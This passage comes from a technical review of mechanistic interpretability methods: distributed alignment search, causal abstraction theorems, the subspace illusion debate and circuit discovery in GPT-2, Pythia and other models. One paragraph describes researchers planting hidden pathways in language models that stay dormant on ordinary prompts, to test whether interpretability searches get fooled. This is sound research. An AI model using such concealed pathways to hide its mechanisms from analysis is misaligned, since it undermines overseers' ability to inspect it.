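Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply DAS to a large general-purpose language model, in *Interpretability at Scale*. They extended the method to learn the size of each subspace and applied it to Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if an amount of money lay between two bounds, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

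Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. One checks the lower bound as a separate step, and another checks both bounds separately. The IIA of these two matched or exceeded the model's accuracy of 85%. The other two, which use the midpoint of the bounds or treat the interval as a single variable, peaked at about 72%. Random rotations scored about 50% for the first two algorithms and 60% for the others. The first two algorithms are compatible, since marginalizing the upper-bound check in the second gives the first.

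More recent work uses swaps to separate algorithms that are harder to tell apart. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months in a circle, so it might move six steps around the circle from August, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

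They used DAS to look for three variables at the last token of the prompt: the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Swaps of the first two variables worked more than 95% of the time in the input to layer 18's MLP (the block of units that transforms the information at each position). Just after this block, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the rate for the answer reached 100% soon afterwards. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

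These scores show where the model combines the two numbers, but both algorithms would fit them. Feucht and colleagues therefore swapped activations between tasks. When they moved the sum from a prompt such as "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", with about the same accuracy as it normally has on such questions. When they moved activations from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, the model produced 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but moving them into the addition prompt produced different numbers. A model that had only moved around a circle of twelve months would not have distinguished the two sums.

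Swaps between tasks were less reliable than swaps within a task. Slightly more than 60% of the swaps from months to addition gave the predicted sum, counting cases where the model added an extra 100 and answered 114 instead of 14. The between-task results are still better evidence for addition than the near-perfect scores within each task, because the two algorithms predict different answers for between-task swaps.

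DAS is slow when nobody knows where to look, because it has to learn a new rotation for each candidate location. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first records how swapping each variable of the algorithm changes the algorithm's output, and how swapping each part of the network changes the network's output. It then pairs variables with parts that have similar effects, using optimal transport, a method for moving one collection of points onto another with the least total movement. A separate set of inputs determines how many parts to use and how strongly to change them, and a third set provides the final score.

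| Task | Method | IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | DAS | 99.7% | 184 seconds |
| Hierarchical equality | PLOT | 99.3% | 4 seconds |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | DAS at every layer | 89.6% | 510 minutes |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | DAS where PLOT points | 87.5% | 25 minutes |

On hierarchical equality, PLOT changes individual units without rotation, whereas in the 2023 experiments no alignment to individual units scored above 73%. The networks and interventions differ, so the two are not directly comparable, but the contrast illustrates why a low score is weak evidence against an algorithm. As Wu and colleagues note, the search may have missed a good alignment.

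### How many swaps are enough

Nobody can test every swap in a language model. Even the hierarchical equality task, if it uses 100 objects instead of three, has 100 million inputs and 10¹⁶ pairs of base and source inputs. Researchers therefore test a sample of swaps, and Asiaee works out what they can conclude from it.

The first step is to declare the distribution of inputs and interventions that the score is about. If the researcher draws n swaps independently from this distribution, and fixes n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the measured score is within

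√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A margin of five percentage points then takes 738 swaps, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. One way to construct them uses an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets on each test result at odds that would be fair if the true score were 80%. If the true score is 80%, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most one in twenty. The researcher repeats this game for every candidate score and rejects those for which the gambler has reached $20. The remaining scores form a 95% interval.

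Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The proposed explanations were smaller networks that kept some of the 512 units in one layer, and one kept the 256 units whose activations varied most. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the smaller network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify a score of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for a simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality.

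When the chance of swapping each unit rose to 50%, the score of the same smaller network fell to 68.9%. Both scores are correct, but they were measured under different distributions of swaps, so how informative a certificate is depends on the distribution it specifies.

Choosing the best of many candidates also makes a score look better than it is. One remedy is to divide the permitted error equally among the candidates' confidence intervals. With 20 candidates and a total error of 5%, each interval gets 0.25%. DAS effectively chooses among infinitely many rotations, so its final score should come from inputs it did not use to learn the rotation.

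### What a score of 90% means

A researcher who has certified an IIA of 90% on fresh inputs can expect the algorithm to predict the network's output correctly on about nine out of ten further swaps from the same distribution. This is more than a test of ordinary behaviour can provide, but whether 90% is impressive depends on the task. If nine out of ten swaps leave the variable unchanged, units that do nothing would also score 90%. Chang and colleagues therefore report separate scores for swaps that change the variable and swaps that do not. The network's mistakes also limit the score, so 85% was about the highest one could expect for Alpaca.

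An algorithm that scores 90% may be right about some kinds of input and wrong about others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons. They found a subspace that seemed to represent the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. Swaps worked well between inputs where "A and B" was false, which makes the answer the same as C, but failed when they mixed these inputs with ones where "A and B" was true. The subspace appeared to hold C rather than the answer. If each comparison is true half the time, a subspace that holds exactly C would score 13/16, or 81%, which is close to the measured 78%.

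Li and colleagues find such patterns by drawing a graph that connects two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then looking for densely connected groups. In one task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had to recall an item from a list of ten short descriptions. The hypothesis that the model looks up the item by position held for the first three descriptions and the last one, but failed for those in the middle.

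However, high scores within a group can be misleading. A subspace for the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should not change the language, so a subspace with no effect on the output would have scored just as high.

Even a perfect score may not show what a subspace represents. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues studied how BERT, an early language model, judges whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. They found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second search split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words. The subspace contained the information needed to work out the relation, but the model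 may not have worked it out yet. For hierarchical equality, the same check did not find the identity of the first object, which supports the claim that the network had computed whether the objects were equal.

A swap can also produce the right answer by a route the network never normally uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they did not affect ordinary behaviour, but unusual activations could switch them on. Liu and Chen could also turn them off to see which swaps depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", they trained DAS on models with pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range. Searching for a high score led DAS to rely on the planted pathways, which supplied more than half of the margin behind the answer in 81–100% of its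 successes.

This seems less common in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, but that was for a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the directions most likely to hold the real variable. Their test is unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the true rates could be higher.

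## Whether any network can be matched to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search can only rotate a network's activations before swapping part of them, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex alignment maps. A network might store a variable in a curved pattern that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, therefore allowed alignment maps of any form and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network that solves a task then counts as implementing every algorithm that solves it.

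### The theorem

Their alignment map uses a reversible function to turn each layer's activations into an equally long list of numbers. The researcher assigns different numbers in the list to different variables of the algorithm. To swap a variable, the researcher replaces its numbers with those from the source input and converts the list back into activations. DAS is the special case in which the function is a rotation.

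The theorem has five premises:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
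- The network gives the right output on every input.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second premise, if one ignores rounding. The third premise can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice. Because of the last premise, the algorithm must match the network's ordinary outputs, and only its intermediate steps can be chosen freely.

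The proof goes through the network layer by layer. It uses coordinates in which any single number identifies the whole state, for activations that inputs actually produce. There are enough real numbers to do this because the inputs are countable. Any one coordinate is then enough to work out the algorithm's variables.

A swap mixes serial numbers from different inputs. No input produces this mixture, so the function can convert it into any activations that are not already in use. The mixture also determines what the algorithm would output after the same swap, so the function converts it into activations that make the rest of the network give that output. The third premise guarantees that such activations exist, and there are uncountably many of them, so some are always unused.

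### Making compare-and-select fit

The theorem does not strictly cover the max network, which takes real numbers as inputs and outputs a number instead of an item from a list. But we can build a suitable map by hand. For any two positive inputs, the activations a, b and c determine both x1 and x2, so we can translate the activations into the three numbers W, x1 and x2. A swap replaces W and keeps x1 and x2.

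If the source and base have the same W, nothing changes. Otherwise the result is contradictory, for example "the inputs are 1 and 3, and the first is larger". We can choose any unused activations to represent this case. Reversing the sign of the gap gives the output we want:

| Base input | W | Activations (a, b, c) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0, as normal | (0, 2, 4) | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 1, after a swap | (0, −2, 4) | 1 |
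| (3, 1) | 1, as normal | (2, 0, 4) | 3 |
| (3, 1) | 0, after a swap | (−2, 0, 4) | 1 |

Leaving ties aside, compare-and-select now passes every swap of W. A ReLU never outputs a negative number. A less tidy map could avoid negative values by using states in which a and b are both positive, but no input produces those states either. In both versions, the map does the selecting. It uses both inputs to convert each contradictory case into activations that make the network output the number the algorithm would choose.

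The same trick works for absurd algorithms, including one that depends on a decimal digit, even though the max network does nothing with decimal digits. In this algorithm, a variable P records whether the third decimal digit of x1 is even, and the output is the larger input if P is correct and zero otherwise. After a swap that makes P wrong, we set the activations to (x1, x2, −x1 − x2), a state that no positive inputs produce. The network then outputs zero, as the algorithm does.

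### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The theorem only shows that a map exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. They first tested this on a small network that solved the hierarchical equality task more than 99% of the time. With rotations, the accuracy of interchange interventions fell in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With the more flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the variables appeared to be located depended on the kind of map.

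Flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. But for an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small.

The second task was indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", a language model should continue with "Anna". The algorithm identifies the repeated name, then outputs the other one. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. With flexible maps, interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect for models of every size with random, untrained weights.

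A random model cannot have learned to look for repeated names, but its activations still contain information about the prompt, and a flexible map can use it to work out the answer. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may hide variables that a network uses, but without that restriction there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

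### Rocks that compute

Philosophers have faced a similar problem since at least 1988, when Hilary Putnam argued that ordinary physical systems implement every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. By his argument, a rock warming in the sun implements an automaton that alternates between states A and B. If we label the rock's temperature "A" in the first minute, "B" in the second, "A" in the third and so on, the rock passes through the right states in the right order, but only because we chose the labels to fit.

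David Chalmers replied that an implementation needs more than the right sequence of states. The system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way. The mapping must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances, and the labels on the rock fail this condition because they cover only what actually happened.

Causal abstraction also makes these demands, since it assigns separate groups of numbers to separate variables and tests the effects of interventions. The theorem shows that the demands are not enough if the coordinates can be chosen freely. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than earlier ones.

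They nevertheless keep a broad definition of implementation, which they illustrate with a circuit for hierarchical equality. In this circuit, D1 checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses the result. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The usual tree algorithm, which compares each pair and then compares the results, is still an abstraction of this circuit under a suitable change of variables. Setting the algorithm's first comparison to False corresponds to setting D1 to False and rewriting the rule for D2 so that it gives True exactly when the second pair does not match.

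Geiger and colleagues accept that such a map gives perfect control over the circuit, so they are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to know how a system will respond to new inputs or further training, and a contrived map is little help with that. This answer preserves the definition of implementation, but it means that showing a network implements an algorithm no longer shows that the algorithm is the mechanism behind the network's behaviour. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact transformations guarantee that two models agree under matched interventions, but do not establish where the network represents each variable.

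### The subspace illusion

Even swaps along a straight direction can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input x. The network has three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2h2 + h3. Only h3 passes the input to the output. Unit h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h2 could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero for every input.

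With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction in which h1 and h2 increase equally changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h3 would have given the same output, but here h3 stays at 1. The difference in h1 between the two inputs determined the size of the change, and part of that change went into h2.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs so far. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed very little to the task. At least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output, so it has many disconnected directions.

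The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the swap.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
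| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that most faithful directions also have a disconnected part, because nothing prevents activations from varying along directions that the next layer ignores. In the copying network, even h3 has such a part. When they removed it, the swap from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the one unit that really carries the signal.

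The figure of 1.8 comes from using the shorter vector left after removing the disconnected part. In this network, restoring that vector to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did, removes the loss completely and gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss even larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 when its length is restored, so both directions pass the test. With reduced lengths, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and looks better than h3. Either way, the test does not identify the illusion in the example that introduced it.

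Wu and colleagues also doubted the evidence from GPT-2. The model solves the task 91.6% of the time, so they would read an interchange intervention accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model can share a signal, so moving the log-odds by half is significant even if the answer rarely changes. The result for the whole MLP is harder to dismiss, because if the MLP passed on the order of the names, swapping all of it should have worked at least as well as swapping one direction, unless another part of the MLP cancelled the signal. The illusion therefore seems real, but in this case the low accuracy would have given anyone who used the standard score reason to doubt that the variable had been found.

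### Which maps to allow

Allowing only linear maps is enough to rule out compare-and-select for the max network. The output is a weighted sum of a, b and c, so any linear swap changes it by a weighted sum of the source activations minus the same weighted sum of the base activations. Compare-and-select requires all sources with W = 1 to have the same effect. These sources have many different values of a and c, so the weights on a and c in this change must be zero. The same argument for sources with W = 0 shows that the weight on b must be zero. The swap then never changes the output, so compare-and-select fails.

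Larger networks offer more ways to match an algorithm. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, prove that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions if one clearly separates the inputs into two classes and the other steers the output. They trained such a map on Pythia-1B for an invented grammar rule, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The model does not follow this rule, but using the map to swap the subject's gender strongly shifted its output from "is" towards "are", even in sentences not used to train the map.

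Their second example could fool a researcher because its variable, whether the units carry a 1 to the tens, is plausible. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to more than nine, so they carry a 1. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Earlier work had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations, but a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions succeeded. When Sutter and colleagues removed these two dimensions from the activations, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%. The model hardly needed the supposed carry variable to add, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

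Restricting maps to rotations made both effects weaker, but the 2026 paper proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. Rejecting swaps that produce unusual activations would not be enough either. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that harmless and misleading swaps can both move activations away from their normal range, so distance from that range is not enough to tell them apart. It also notes that a parasite feature can move activations to a state that the model normally reaches from other inputs.

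Linear maps may also be too restrictive, because some small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. As of 2025, however, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly.

Researchers could allow non-linear maps but report how complex a map has to be to reach a given accuracy. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, maps made from eight-layer reversible networks were nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance. The contrast between a trained and a random model is informative, but it doesn't provide a cut-off for how complex a map may be. Researchers who train probes, which are small models that predict a variable from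 activations, never settled the same debate about complexity.

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new inputs. In the indirect object task, the flexible maps did fail when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues rely most on this kind of test. For example, if a child has learned a general algorithm for comparing pairs of shapes and faces, the same algorithm should work for arrows. The researchers also cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

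The result of a generalisation test depends heavily on how new the inputs are. The flexible maps generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, even in random models. Parasite features also passed tests on new sentences, because gender does separate the activations and the steering direction does change the verb. Testing generalisation can therefore expose a map that has memorised answers, but it may not expose one that connects two real but unrelated directions.

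One response is to make an explicit assumption about how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues (2025) advised choosing which maps to use case by case, with linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations. The result is then conditional on the representations being linear. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, propose assumptions strong enough to determine the algorithm's variables from measurements of the network, without a candidate algorithm. They assume that units influence one another only through a few hidden factors, and that each factor has "anchors", which are units linked to that factor alone. Under these assumptions, the factors are unique up to simple changes such as relabelling.

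These assumptions concern which units influence which others. In the max network, all three hidden units receive both inputs and feed into the same output, so the pattern of influence does not distinguish the gap from the sum. The method works only on a network whose connections already reflect the algorithm's structure.

Another option is to compare networks with each other instead of with an algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests this on 600 transformers built to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Some sort the numbers, and others count them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. This comparison avoids fitting a map to a proposed algorithm, but measuring similarity this way still requires assuming that a linear transformation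 is the right way to match one network's activations to another's.

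## Circuits as the part of the network that does the work

Unlike a test for causal abstraction, work on circuits can start without a candidate algorithm. The researcher looks for the parts of the network that produce a behaviour, disables everything else and checks whether the remaining parts still behave like the whole network.

An ablation disables a part of the network by replacing its activation with a value meant to remove its contribution. Some value is required because downstream units still take the part's activation as input. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input, as in an interchange intervention.

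### A subgraph is only one of four ingredients

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation graph that contains the input, the output and some of the edges connecting them. To run a circuit C on an input x, we run the whole network on x but put ablated values on every edge outside C. We can then compare the result, C(x), with the network's normal output, M(x).

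Whether a subgraph C is the circuit for a behaviour therefore depends on the inputs that define the behaviour, the metric for comparing outputs and the ablation rule. Some definitions also restrict the size of C. For example, *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reserves the term "circuit" for minimal subgraphs.

Suppose someone proposes b and c as the circuit in the max network and leaves out a. If we set a to zero, the network outputs the average of the two inputs whenever x1 is larger. With inputs again uniform on the unit square, its mean output over all inputs falls from 2/3 to 7/12. When x2 is larger, a is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. b and c are therefore a perfect circuit for the narrower behaviour of returning the larger number when x2 exceeds x1.

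Setting a to its average of 1/6 produces different errors. The output is 1/12 too high whenever x2 is larger. When x1 is larger, the output is too high if the gap between the inputs is below 1/6 and too low if it is above. The table also includes resample ablation, which replaces a with its value on an independent random input.

| Replacement for a | Change in average output | Average size of error | Average squared error |
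|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.083 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| Its average, 1/6 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.014 |
| Its value on another input | 0 | 0.117 | 0.028 |

Zero ablation gives the smallest average absolute error, but mean ablation gives the smallest squared error. If we accept an average absolute error of up to 0.09, b and c qualify as a circuit under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. If we instead accept a squared error of up to 0.015, they qualify under mean ablation but not under zero ablation.

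The average output is an especially poor metric here. If we replace all three hidden units with their averages, the network outputs (1/6 + 1/6 + 1) / 2 = 2/3 on every input. This equals its normal average output, so a circuit with no hidden units would get a perfect score.

The ablation rule also determines whether constant signals belong to the circuit. Suppose the behaviour covers only pairs of inputs that add up to 1. Unit c then equals 1 on every input. Mean and resample ablation over these inputs leave c unchanged, so the circuit needs only a and b. Zero-ablating c lowers every output by 0.5, so under that rule the circuit must also include c. Whether c belongs to the mechanism depends on whether we want to explain where the constant comes from.

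### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In their example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Their metric was the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the right name over the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 on sentences generated from 15 templates, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

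Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They changed what one head sent to a chosen later part of the model, using its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names, and kept the routes through other heads fixed. This technique is called path patching. It led them to 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
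| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are knocked out |

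According to Wang and colleagues, these heads together discard the repeated name and output the other one. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's activations with their averages over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name should come next, but not which name is repeated. Zero ablation had given noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average activation.

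They judged the circuit by three criteria. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the model runs with everything outside C ablated. M is the whole model, and C \ K is C without the parts in K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of parts of C.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of C, there should be a set K of other parts of C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

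Completeness matters when a network has two routes to the same answer and either one is enough. A circuit C containing only one route is faithful, but if we remove that route, K, the rest of the circuit (C \ K) can no longer do the task, while the rest of the model (M \ K) still can. Minimality also has to account for redundancy, because removing one of two interchangeable heads may change nothing unless K already includes the other.

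The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of it. On minimality, each head made a difference of at least 1% of the model's score for at least one choice of K.

The circuit was weakest on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. The gaps were small when K was chosen at random or was a whole class of heads, but they reached 3.09, or 87% of the full score, when a search built K one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

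A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it would have ranked above the full circuit on faithfulness alone. Testing random choices of K easily revealed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the targeted search found gaps of similar size in both circuits.

Wang and colleagues also left all the MLPs running, so the 87% is the score of 26 heads and the MLPs together. They did not explain the MLPs' role, although the model cannot do the task if every MLP after the first is knocked out.

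### Finding circuits edge by edge

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the metric and the level of detail of the graph, and pairs each prompt with a corrupted prompt that does not call for the behaviour. ACDC then works as follows:

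1. Start with the whole graph and go to the output.
2. Take one incoming edge and replace its value with its value on the corrupted prompt, keeping all earlier replacements in place.
3. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the original model.
4. Remove the edge permanently if the increase is below a threshold τ, and otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the other incoming edges, then for each earlier node in turn.

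The usual measure in step 3 is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small should choose a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

How much error removing an edge adds depends on which edges are already gone. In the max network, with resample ablation and squared error, cutting the edge from b to the output adds an error of 1/36. Cutting the edge from a as well leaves the error at 1/36. A threshold therefore removes both edges if it is above 1/36 and keeps both if it is below.

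ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all the edges at once. If L is the metric and e is the value on an edge, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge is

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The derivative measures how quickly the metric changes as the edge's value starts to move away from its clean value. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, are enough to estimate the effect of every edge in the graph. This method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), defines the circuit as the edges with the largest estimated effects.

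The estimate fails when the derivative changes between the clean and corrupted values. In the max network with clean input (0.4, 0.7) and corrupted input (0.9, 0.7), corrupting the edge from x1 to a raises a from 0 to 0.2 and the output from 0.7 to 0.8. But at the clean input, the ReLU in a is off, so the derivative is zero and EAP estimates no effect.

A later version, EAP-IG, averages the derivative at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. As x1 rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the ReLU is on for the last 40% of the change. While it is on, the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of x1, so the average derivative is 0.2. Multiplying this by the change in x1, 0.5, gives the correct effect of 0.1.

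Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This was surprising because, on the one task where they compared EAP's estimates with the true effects, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation. They recommended using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing is ablated, so all its derivatives there are zero.

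The components that either method finds depend on the metric it uses. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC missed the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

### How much the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in how large the parts were, whether they ablated nodes, edges or whole paths, what replacement value they used, and which token positions they intervened on. They also differed in whether they removed information from a normal run or restored it in a corrupted one, and in whether they intervened on the circuit or on everything outside it.

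Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit. Ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating nodes, and resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating every token position, including those that the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of edges at particular positions but tested it by ablating nodes. With edge ablation at those positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

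The original 87% also comes from comparing averages, so errors on different prompts can cancel out, as they do in the max network. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Miller and colleagues found a counterpart to the constant unit c in a tiny transformer built to output the proportion of x's so far in a string. One edge carries only token positions to an attention head. Resample ablation preserves this information because the positions are the same for every input, while zero ablation destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit but searched with resample ablation, so their algorithms seemed to miss it. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three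 algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies an ablation method and a metric. I think this makes circuits relative to the researcher's question rather than arbitrary. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 predicts that a name comes next should use zero ablation, while one who takes that for granted and wants to know how it selects the name should use mean ablation.

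Many studies make a choice that is harder to defend. They find a set of edges but test the nodes, keeping every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this on 75 circuits for copying sequences in five Pythia models. Testing the nodes raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Accuracy measured this way may therefore depend on edges that the researcher has claimed are unnecessary.

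The choice of prompts can change which circuit is found, even when the task stays the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for common and rare tokens, although these were largely interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits found with EAP-IG.

### Testing the circuit hypothesis

Shi and colleagues tested the broader hypothesis that small subnetworks carry out a language model's abilities. They turned it into three strict statistical tests:

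- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half the inputs, within ten percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is knocked out, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They ran these tests on six published circuits. The two in transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. Of the four found in trained models, the induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed the test for minimality. The indirect-object circuit and the circuit for choosing a later year failed all three.

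Failing the equivalence test is only weak evidence against a circuit, because a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input would fail. The minimality results are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random subgraphs with 90% as many edges as the whole model. But when Shi and colleagues used resample ablation, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out either circuit. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore unreliable evidence that the circuit contains everything the task needs.

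### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that fixes the prompts, the corrupted prompts and the metric, so that researchers can compare discovery methods. It defines faithfulness as

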